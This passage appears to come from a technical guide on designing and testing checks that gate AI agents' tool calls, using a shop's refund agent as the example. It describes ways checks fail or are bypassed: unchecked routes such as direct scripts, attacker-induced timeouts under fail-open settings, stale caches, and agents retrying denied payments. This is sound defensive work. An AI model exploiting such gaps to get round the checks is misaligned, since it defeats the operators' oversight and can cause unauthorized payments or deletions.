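where S is the list of tools, I the impact rating, σ the ceiling for the task, c the limit for the tool and C the answer from the outside service. The first two tests compare values already in memory, while clearance needs a web request. If someone asks an agent with a ceiling of 1 to delete a file, the gate denies the call at the impact test and never sends the request. Strands Agents' *Interventions*, part of the documentation for a toolkit for building agents, describes the same pattern of ordered tests that stop early.

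This ordering speeds up only the calls that the gate denies. Suppose the first two tests take 0.1 ms together and deny 2% of calls, and clearance takes 50 ms. The average delay falls only from 50.1 ms to 49.1 ms, because the other 98% of calls still wait for clearance.

To save time on proper calls, a developer has to let a fast test approve some of them without running the slow one. For example, the shop could let its agent read the product catalogue without sending the call to a judge. This saves much more time, but it carries the risk seen in Claude Code's auto mode, where many unauthorized actions never reached the classifier. The list of exempt calls needs as much care as any other allowlist.

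Stopping at the first failure can also waste time. If a call has two faults, the agent corrects one and then fails on the other at its next attempt. Each attempt takes at least another second of inference. A check can run all of its fast tests and return every fault at once, which adds a fraction of a millisecond.

KAIJU deliberately returns a generic error instead of a specific reason, so that a manipulated agent can't learn the limits by probing them. This suits an agent that reads a lot of untrusted material, but a specific reason is more useful for an agent that mostly makes honest mistakes.

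### Cache what the decision depends on

A cache stores a result so that the check does not have to produce it again. Caching is safest for data that changes rarely and only after a known event. Aegis compiles each policy once and reuses the compiled form, which stays correct until someone edits the policy.

Permissions are riskier to cache. Suppose a check keeps each agent's passport in memory for 60 seconds, and the shop suspends an agent that has started issuing wrong refunds. The check may still treat the passport as active for up to a minute. With limits of ten refunds a minute and $100 per refund, the agent could pay out up to $1,000 after its suspension. The shop can shorten the storage time or clear the cache whenever it suspends an agent.

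A cached decision is correct only if nothing it depended on has changed. A decision about `./cleanup.sh` depends on the script's contents as well as the command, so the cache has to store a fingerprint of the file with the decision. It should also store the user, the environment and the policy version. Some decisions should never be cached. A $40 refund may be proper the first time and a duplicate the second, even though the two calls are identical.

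Stored verdicts can be reused less often when decisions depend on more information. AgentTrust reuses a judge's verdict only if both the action and its context are the same as before. Yang simulated 100 sessions of 50 turns each, and none of the 5,000 evaluations matched an earlier one. The simulation added new text at every turn, which made matches impossible, but real conversations also grow with each turn.

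AgentTrust therefore has a second method for cases where less than 20% of the context has changed and the changes are all at the end. It sends the judge only the new text and a summary of the previous verdict. In the simulation, this method applied to 89% of evaluations and reduced the estimated amount of text sent by 87%. The simulation didn't run a model, so it doesn't show how much time the method saves or whether the verdicts remain correct. AgentTrust also instructs the judge not to analyse the earlier material again, so a mistake in one verdict can carry over into later ones.

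### Run the check alongside other work

A check can run while the agent or a tool does something else, as long as the action takes effect only after the verdict. Suppose a judge takes 1.5 seconds and the payment system takes 0.2 seconds to pay a refund. The table shows three ways to arrange them, with times measured from when the judge starts.

| Arrangement | Verdict arrives | Refund paid | Outcome |
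|---|---|---|---|
| The refund waits for the judge | 1.5 s | 1.7 s | In time, with a delay of 1.5 s |
| The refund and the judge start together | 1.5 s | 0.2 s | 1.3 s too late |
| The judge runs while the server spends 1 s preparing a preview, and the payment waits for both | 1.5 s | 1.7 s | In time, with a delay of 0.5 s |

When the refund and the judge start together, the check delays nothing and also prevents nothing. It can still alert someone, but the money has gone. A verdict arrives in time only if

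start of check + duration of check ≤ moment the action takes effect

The preview works because preparing it changes nothing, so a developer has to confirm that each preparation step has no side effects. Even fetching a web page can send private data to another server, because the address can contain that data.

Some of the judge's work can begin before the agent proposes a call. In IntentFlow, a model writes the intent contract from the user's request alone, so a developer could start this step while the agent makes its first lookups. Comparing a call with the contract has to wait until the agent has proposed the call's arguments.

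TrueFoundry sells a gateway for model requests that checks the user's input while the model is already working on it, which adds no wait when the input passes. This is reasonable as long as the gateway can hold back the model's answer. If the gateway has to alter the input, for example to remove personal data, it does so before sending the request, and the user has to wait for that to finish.

Streaming displays an answer while the model is still generating it, so a check that needs the whole answer finishes too late to withhold it. TrueFoundry's output checks need the complete text, so its gateway does not apply them to streamed responses. A developer who turns on streaming to make an application feel faster also turns off those checks.

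### Judge reversible actions afterwards

When the shop can undo an action, the agent can carry it out at once and a judge can review it later. The length of the delay matters because the agent keeps working in the meantime. The fast agent completes a step every 1.2 seconds, so it takes only one or two more steps while a judge spends 1.5 seconds on a review. If the reviews run overnight, it may take thousands.

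Those further steps can make a reversible action permanent. If the agent changes the delivery address on the wrong order, an employee can correct it in a few seconds, but only until the warehouse sends the parcel. The shop should therefore hold shipments and any other irreversible actions until the judge has reviewed the changes they depend on.

This arrangement can let the judge review every call within the same time budget as judging only a tenth of them. Suppose 36 of the 40 calls are reversible and 4 are not. The fast check examines all 40, and the judge reviews the 36 in the background. At each of the 4 irreversible calls, the agent waits 1.5 seconds for the judge's verdict, and any earlier reviews finish in the meantime. The total delay is again about 8.1 seconds.

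With this approach, the shop runs 40 judgments per task instead of 4 and gets more false alarms. It also needs a judge that can handle several reviews at once and a tested way to undo each kind of action. When the judge rejects a step, the agent may have to discard later work that depends on it.

### Decide what happens when the check does not answer

A check can crash, lose its connection or take too long, so the framework needs a timeout. The timeout is the longest the framework will wait before it treats the check as having returned no result.

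A timeout set at the 99th percentile would cut off 1% of calls even when nothing is broken, which would affect about a third of 40-call tasks. For OAP's hosted service, a half-second timeout would leave ample room above 77 ms. The same limit would cut off almost every answer from a judge that normally takes 1.5 seconds, so each check needs its own timeout.

A long timeout slows the agent during an outage. If the check is down, the timeout is ten seconds and the framework fails open, a 40-call task takes 400 seconds longer and every call runs unchecked. After several timeouts in a row, the framework should stop waiting for the check and apply its failure rule immediately. It can then retry the check every minute or so.

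Suppose a check answers 99.9% of calls. The chance that it fails at least once in 40 calls is

1 − 0.999⁴⁰ ≈ 3.9%

A framework that fails closed therefore interrupts about 4% of tasks, or about 39 a day at a company that runs 1,000 such tasks daily. If the framework fails open, all the tasks continue, but about 40 calls a day run unchecked.

The case for failing open depends on check failures being unrelated to what the calls contain. If they are unrelated and one call in a thousand is wrong, 40 unchecked calls a day would include a wrong one about every 25 days. But an attacker can change what a call contains, and may be able to cause the timeout that lets a harmful call through by making the agent send a flood of calls or one call that takes very long to analyse.

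A series of checks is more likely to fail than a single check. AWS describes three validation checkpoints around an agent's tool calls. If each checkpoint depended on a separate service with 99.9% availability, at least one would fail in about 11% of tasks with 40 tool calls.

Retrying a failed check helps when failures are brief and unrelated. With 99.9% availability, two independent failures in a row would happen once in a million calls. But 99.9% availability can also mean one 43-minute outage a month, during which an immediate retry would fail too. Retrying is usually safe because a check does not carry out the action, but a check that counts calls against a quota must avoid counting the same call twice.

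The right response to a failure depends on the action, as in this example for the shop.

| Action | If the check does not answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the public product catalogue | Allow | The agent can do little harm |
| Save a draft reply to a customer | Allow, and review before sending | The draft has no effect until someone sends it |
| Issue a refund | Hold and try again | The customer can wait a few minutes |
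| Delete a database | Deny | A mistake could stop the business |

A small set of rules on the agent's own computer can enforce this table even when the hosted check is unreachable. Some systems already have a safe default. KAIJU denies a call if the clearance service is unreachable or too slow, and AgentTrust sends the action for review if its judge fails. Review works only if someone is available to do it, so an agent that runs overnight should deny those actions until morning. OAP fails closed by default, but operators can make it fail open during development or migration, and it logs when they do. A team should search its logs for that setting before the agent goes live.

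The message to the agent should make clear whether the check was unavailable or the action was forbidden. When a call fails in KAIJU, a component that repairs plans may try different parameters or another tool. That is useful when a website is down. But if the clearance service has timed out, the agent may abandon a proper call and try a worse one, even though waiting a few seconds would have been enough.

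### Recheck the target when the action runs

The longer the wait between the check and the action, the more likely a record is to change in that time. If an order changes once a day on average, at random times, the chance that it changes during a 53 ms check is less than one in a million. During a two-hour wait for an employee's approval, it is about 8%.

Some systems routinely involve long waits. OpenAI's tools for building agents let an application store a run that is waiting for approval and resume it later. Even short waits are less safe than the averages suggest, because changes are not randomly timed. For example, two agents working on the same complaint may try to refund the same order within the same second.

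A fast check can also return an outdated decision. In the Agent Control Specification, Microsoft's design for connecting policies to agents, the program that runs the agent supplies a snapshot of the session, which must include the approval state and earlier tool calls. If the program takes the approval state from an old record, the policy evaluates outdated information.

The payment system can prevent this by comparing version numbers when the action runs. Suppose a customer has asked for a full refund on order 1082, which cost $40.

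1. At 10:00, the check reads version 7 of the order, which has had no refund, and approves a $40 refund. It stores "version 7" with the approval.
2. At 10:20, an employee refunds the $40 by hand. The payment system changes the order to version 8.
3. At 10:30, the agent's call reaches the payment system with the approval for version 7. The numbers differ, so the system rejects the call.
4. The check reads version 8, finds that nothing remains to refund and denies the request.

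The version number must come from the check. If the agent read the order again at 10:30 and put "version 8" in its call, the numbers would match even though nobody had approved a refund on that version. The payment system also has to compare the numbers and pay the refund in one transaction.

IntentFlow's fingerprint of the approved call, which Ameur and colleagues compute from the tool and its arguments, would not detect the employee's refund, because the agent's call is still the same. A safe system needs both conditions:

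call now = call approved, and version now = version checked

If the decision depended on several records, such as the order and the customer's account, the system has to compare each record's version number. If a file has no version number, the system can compare a fingerprint of its contents instead.

Rechecking can become slow when a record changes often. Suppose a judge takes 1.5 seconds to approve a change to a stock count that changes once a second on average. The count would stay the same during the check only 22% of the time, so the agent would need four or five attempts on average, each with a 1.5-second wait. The developer should instead ask the judge only about facts that stay fixed, such as whether the customer requested the change. The system that holds the stock count can then check the current number at the moment it makes the change.

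## Test the check before relying on it

A check can catch an outdated approval or a wrong order number only in calls that reach it. Testers should therefore measure coverage, the share of the agent's actions that go through the check, before they examine the check's decisions.

### Measure which actions reach the check

A check attached to `refund_payment` misses any refund the agent makes another way, such as by running a script that calls the payment system directly.

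*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) identifies 15 routes for an agent's actions, including calls to tool servers, direct network connections, and background processes that keep running after a tool call has ended. It also compares eight arrangements, from no check to a check in the operating system's kernel, the core program that handles file and network operations. The paper's tool, also called guardscope, predicts a check's coverage from the check's source code and then measures it on a working installation.

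1. It starts the agent's software, the check, and a separate sensor that records activity in the kernel.
2. It sends one action that the policy must deny. The measurement begins only if the check refuses the action and logs the refusal. Otherwise, a check that was still starting up would appear to miss everything.
3. It makes the agent's software carry out 15 fixed actions without a language model, so every run is the same.
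4. It compares the check's log with the sensor's record.
5. It labels each action as checked, bypassed, or prevented by something other than the policy, such as a network filter.

The team ran guardscope with two agent programs, Pi and OpenClaw, and with several checks, including a gateway from Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and a kernel-level check called ActPlane. The table shows two of the results. The "other actions" wrote files, started processes, read credentials or opened network connections directly.

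| Arrangement | Tool calls checked | Other actions checked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pi's permission rules and Microsoft's gateway | 7 of 7 | 0 of 8 | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| ActPlane in the kernel | 0 of 7 | 7 of 8 | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The two arrangements checked different actions, so together they might have covered 14 of the 15, although the team did not run that combination. But a kernel check receives only details such as file paths and network addresses, so it could not compare an order number with a customer's request.

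The 47% comes from 15 actions that used only four of the 15 routes, so it is not an estimate of coverage for other agents. An agent limited to tool calls, for example, would have had every action checked by the first arrangement in the table. Toyoda and colleagues also point out that a check can still make the wrong decision about an action.

The shop can run a simpler test without a kernel sensor. In a test copy of the payment system, it can make one small refund through each route it knows, then compare the payment records with the check's log. Any refund without a matching decision in the log has bypassed the check. The shop should repeat the test after a denial, because *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) describes a defence in which blocking one call could change whether a later call was inspected as usual.

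### Build a test set with five parts

Once the shop knows which actions reach the check, it can test the decisions.

| Part | Example at the shop | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls | A $140 refund with a $100 limit | Whether money moved, and whether the check gave a readable denial |
| Permitted calls with the wrong target | $40 refunded on order 1028 instead of 1082 | Which order changed, and the kind of wrong target |
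| Commands of equal effect | Several ways to delete the 2025 drafts | Which files disappeared, and whether the wording changed the decision |
| Ordinary work | Typical refunds and reports | Tasks completed, false alarms, requests for approval and added time |
| Slow or missing answers | The check crashes during a refund | Whether the refund ran, and how long the agent waited |

Forbidden calls are the easiest test cases to write because they can be derived from the rules. A $100 limit, for example, needs tests at $100 and $100.01. The test should also let the agent continue after a denial. In the part of the APort Vault benchmark where the policy permitted no payments, Uchibeke recorded 9,385 denied payment calls in 4,960 evaluations, so models often tried again.

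A check can stop a call without correctly judging it to be forbidden. *Same Operation, Different Permission* tested a small Qwen model as a judge with two ways of producing its answers. Both versions stopped all 80 forbidden operations, but one stopped 58 of them only because its answers were unusable. That version let 10 of 80 permitted operations run, while the other let 71 run.

The test set in *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) is a useful starting point for testing wrong targets because every violation in it uses a permitted tool, so a check can't identify violations by the tool's name. The shop should also use only values that every rule permits. It can write the cases in pairs, with the same call for order 1082 in both. The request before the call is about order 1082 in one case and order 1028 in the other. A check that always allows or always blocks will get half of these cases wrong.

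The pairs should cover wrong records, environments, identifiers, scopes and amounts. *Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) suggests where in a task to look for such errors. For example, an agent might silently choose one of several search results or use an outdated account number.

Their study is also a reason to keep adding test cases. They derived safety rules from three existing benchmarks, gave the rules to agents, and generated new scenarios for the same tools. The agents still acted unsafely in more than 20% of the new scenarios. That percentage is approximate because a model labelled the outcomes, but a fixed set of test cases is likely to leave gaps.

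The system's owner should write the commands that make the same change in different ways, because the owner knows which scripts and tools can do so. The owner should run them in an isolated container with copied files, no network access and no real credentials. Each command should first be run without the check to confirm that it works. Otherwise, if a command deleted nothing because of a typo, it would look as if the check had blocked it.

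The owner should score these commands in groups. If a check blocks three of four ways to delete `/exports`, the agent can still delete the folder, so the whole group fails.

The ordinary work in the test should come from real logs and include awkward requests. The shop should count completed tasks as well as calls, because one false alarm can cause many others. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a medical test in which the guard denied patient registration in every ordinary case, and most later calls then failed because the patient did not exist. A larger share of flags will also be right in the test than in live use, where wrong calls are much rarer.

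To test how the framework handles failures, a developer can put a small program between it and the check to delay, drop or corrupt the check's replies. *PolicyGuard* (2026) lists four failures to cover: a timeout, an unreadable reply, a service error and an unrecognized decision. The developer should also test an "allow" that arrives after the timeout. It must not start a call that the framework has already denied. The expected result in each case depends on whether the team chose to fail open or closed for that action.

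### Score the change in the target system

A log entry that reads "deny" records the check's decision but doesn't prove that nothing happened. *ClawsBench* (2026), a benchmark for office agents, instead compares the database before and after each task. For the lamp refund, the only difference should be one $40 refund on order 1082. This comparison also catches duplicate payments and side effects.

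*When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (2026) shows that a score can depend on when the test reads the result. It replayed identical tool calls against a service that took up to 250 milliseconds to save a change. With a longer delay, such as Railway's 48 hours, a test also has to look for scheduled deletions. The tester should restore the starting data between cases so that a refund from one case can't affect the next.

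A fault in the test itself can look like a success. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) describes how a misspelled server name could silently remove a verification step and turn a failure into a pass. The test program should report any planned comparison that did not run. If a model acts as the agent or the judge, each case also needs several runs, because one successful run does not show that the next will succeed.

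### A high score that hides the wrong targets

Suppose the shop tests a check that has fixed limits but no access to the customer's request. The figures are invented.

| Part | Cases | Right outcome | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| Wrong targets | 20 | 3 | 15% |
| Groups of equal commands | 40 | 30 | 75% |
| Ordinary tasks | 300 | 294 | 98% |
| Slow or missing answers | 40 | 40 | 100% |
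| **All cases** | **500** | **467** | **93.4%** |

The check stops every forbidden call but lets 17 of the 20 wrong targets through. The combined score of 93.4% hides this because wrong targets make up only 4% of the cases. If the check had missed all 20, the score would still have been 92.8%.

The worse check can also get the higher combined score. Suppose a second check catches 18 of the wrong targets but interrupts 26 ordinary tasks instead of 6. Its score is 92.4%, lower than the first check's, although the shop might accept 20 more interrupted tasks to catch 15 more misdirected refunds.

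The mix of cases also affects the score. With 200 wrong-target cases and the same 15% success rate on them, the first check's combined score would fall to 72.6%, even though the check was the same. The shop should set a separate requirement for each part before it runs the test.

*Same Operation, Different Permission* also recommends keeping a fixed list of permitted requests that must still work after any change to the check. Improvements elsewhere cannot make up for blocking one of these requests. In one of the paper's experiments, adding a second reviewer removed the only incorrect approval but also rejected 171 permitted requests.

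### What zero failures can show

The check stopped all 100 forbidden calls, but its true miss rate may not be zero. If each call independently has a probability p of getting through, the chance of seeing no misses in n calls is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the upper bound

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if the check misses nothing in 100 calls, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 3%. If the true rate were above 3%, a test of this size would find at least one miss more than 95% of the time. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates a bound of 0.57% for zero failures in 520 trials. The shop would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to show that a rate is below 0.1%.

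The rule applies only when there are no failures. Finding a common fault takes far fewer cases. With 17 misses among 20 independent wrong-target cases, the 95% interval for the miss rate runs from about 62% to 97%, which is enough to reject the check for catching wrong targets.

The trials must also be independent. Suppose the shop writes 100 forbidden requests and has a model rephrase each one 100 times. If the check always treats the variants of a request alike, 99 of the 100 results for each request add no information. The bound is then still 3%, rather than the 0.03% that 10,000 independent trials would give.

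In practice, variants are often partly related. Kaur uses a standard correction for this. If each case has m variants and ρ measures how strongly their results go together, from 0 to 1, the effective number of trials is roughly

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

| ρ | Effective trials from 10,000 variants | Approximate upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 0.1 | 917 | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 198 | 1.5% |
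| 1 | 100 | 3% |

The table gives only a rough guide, and a formal report should use a statistical model of the related results. If a test has no failures, ρ can't be estimated because the results don't vary, so the cautious choice is to count only the 100 original cases. Uchibeke makes a similar choice for the zero result in APort Vault, quoting the bound of 0.38% per attack session instead of 0.0043% per evaluation. When an attacker adapts each message to the last reply, the whole exchange likewise counts as one trial.

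A team can also go wrong by multiplying bounds. Suppose the outside check and the payment system each pass 100 separate tests without a failure. Multiplying their 3% bounds gives 0.09%, but this holds only if their failures are unrelated. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites a bound that doesn't need this assumption, and in this example it is about 3/200, or 1.5%.

These bounds apply only to calls like the ones in the test. If the shop tests only small refunds in dollars, even a million successes would establish little about large refunds in euros.

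### Replay logged traffic without executing it

Logs of past traffic are a good source of ordinary calls for testing a check. The simplest replay gives each logged call to the new check and records its decision, with no tool connected. The check also needs the customer's request and the records as they stood at the time of the call. If it looks up order 1082 today, it may find the refund that the logged call issued and wrongly reject the call as a duplicate.

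A person should review every call where the old and new checks disagree, and a random sample of those where they agree, because both checks can be wrong. If the shop removes personal data from the log, it should give each address its own substitute and use that substitute everywhere the address appears. Deleting the addresses would make it impossible to compare the recipient with the request.

The team has to run the agent as well, with stand-ins for its tools, to find out what it does after a denial. Stand-ins that return old results in their original order can fail. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) describes an agent that makes two harmless lookups in reverse order and receives the wrong result for each. The paper's stand-ins choose a reply by matching the call's arguments and the simulated state of the session.

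A tester should confirm that a replay tool replaces the agent's tools. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a mode called "mocked" that replaces only the model's responses, while tool calls still go to live systems. Replaying the lamp refund in this mode could pay the customer again. Running the replay on a machine with no network access or production credentials prevents this, even if someone chooses the wrong setting.

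Old logs also have gaps. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cautions that they reflect how cases were selected in the past. If employees used to handle difficult refunds themselves, the agent's log will contain mostly easy ones. The team should set aside traffic from a later period during development and use it for a final test.

### Introduce blocking in stages

Replay can't show how people and agents will react to a new check, so the shop should begin blocking gradually.

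1. **Log only.** The new check evaluates live calls, but its decisions have no effect. The existing safeguards stay on.
2. **Pilot.** The check blocks calls for a small group of users or one type of action, and an employee reviews every denial.
3. **Full enforcement.** The check blocks calls for everyone, and the team continues to sample its decisions.

The log-only stage mainly reveals false alarms, because harmful calls are rare. It can't show whether agents recover from a denial or whether employees look for ways around the check, so a pilot is necessary. The shop should decide in advance what result it needs before moving to the next stage, such as at most two false alarms per 1,000 ordinary tasks.

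Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents, supports the log-only stage for individual policies. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* explains that AgentCore evaluates these policies on real requests without letting them block or permit anything. A new policy takes effect immediately unless the developer selects this mode.

*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a company gateway that follows the same sequence. Its usage limits also count activity from before a rule existed. If the shop introduced a monthly refund limit on the 20th, refunds from the first 19 days could use it up immediately. The gateway reports both the saved version of the rules and the version it is enforcing, because the two can differ.

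### Repeat the test after a change

A test result applies to one combination of tools, policies, models and software, but a small change need not mean repeating everything.

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| A new tool, or a new route to an old one | Coverage, then all five parts for that tool |
| A tool's arguments or effects | Wrong targets, equal commands and ordinary work |
| A rule or allowlist | Forbidden calls, ordinary work and a replay of recent traffic |
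| The agent's model | Coverage, wrong targets, ordinary work and recovery after denials |
| The judge's model, instructions or output format | All five parts |
| The agent framework or operating system | Coverage, and slow or missing answers |

A fixed rule makes the same decision on a given call when the agent's model changes, but the new model may propose different calls or use different tools. Changing a judge's output format can also let more forbidden operations execute. In one run in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, six executed when the judge used a structured format with enforced syntax, compared with three when it gave a simple answer. An operating-system update can stop a check from working at all. For example, ActPlane failed to load on two of the kernel versions that Toyoda and colleagues tried.

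When comparing two versions of the check, the team should change one thing at a time and run both on the same cases. It should also add a test case after every incident. *Chronicle* (2026) presents a tool that turns a recorded incident into a repeatable test, in which chosen steps run live and the recording supplies the rest.

### The evidence an assessor should ask for

A claim that a check "blocked 100% of attacks" leaves out most of what an assessor needs. Kaur reviewed nine public safety disclosures from AI developers and found only one harm rate reported with exact numbers of both failures and trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that without the number of trials, even a reported 0% may not mean zero failures, because the figure may be rounded.

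An assessor should ask the team for the following evidence.

- **Coverage:** a list of every known route to each serious action, with the check's log and the target system's records from the coverage test.
- **Versions:** the exact tools, rules, models and settings in the test, and proof that production uses the same ones.
- **Cases:** the test set, who wrote it, and how many independent cases lie behind any variants.
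- **Results:** the number of cases and failures for each of the five parts, including runs that timed out or gave no usable answer.
- **Effects:** records of the target system before and after a sample of the cases.
- **Live use:** false alarms, approvals and overrides from the log-only and pilot stages.
- **Changes:** everything that has changed since the test, and which parts the team repeated.
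- **Known misses:** the cases that still get through, and the safeguard that limits the damage from each.
- **A fresh trial:** permission to write about 20 new wrong-target cases, which the team has not seen, and to watch the check handle them.
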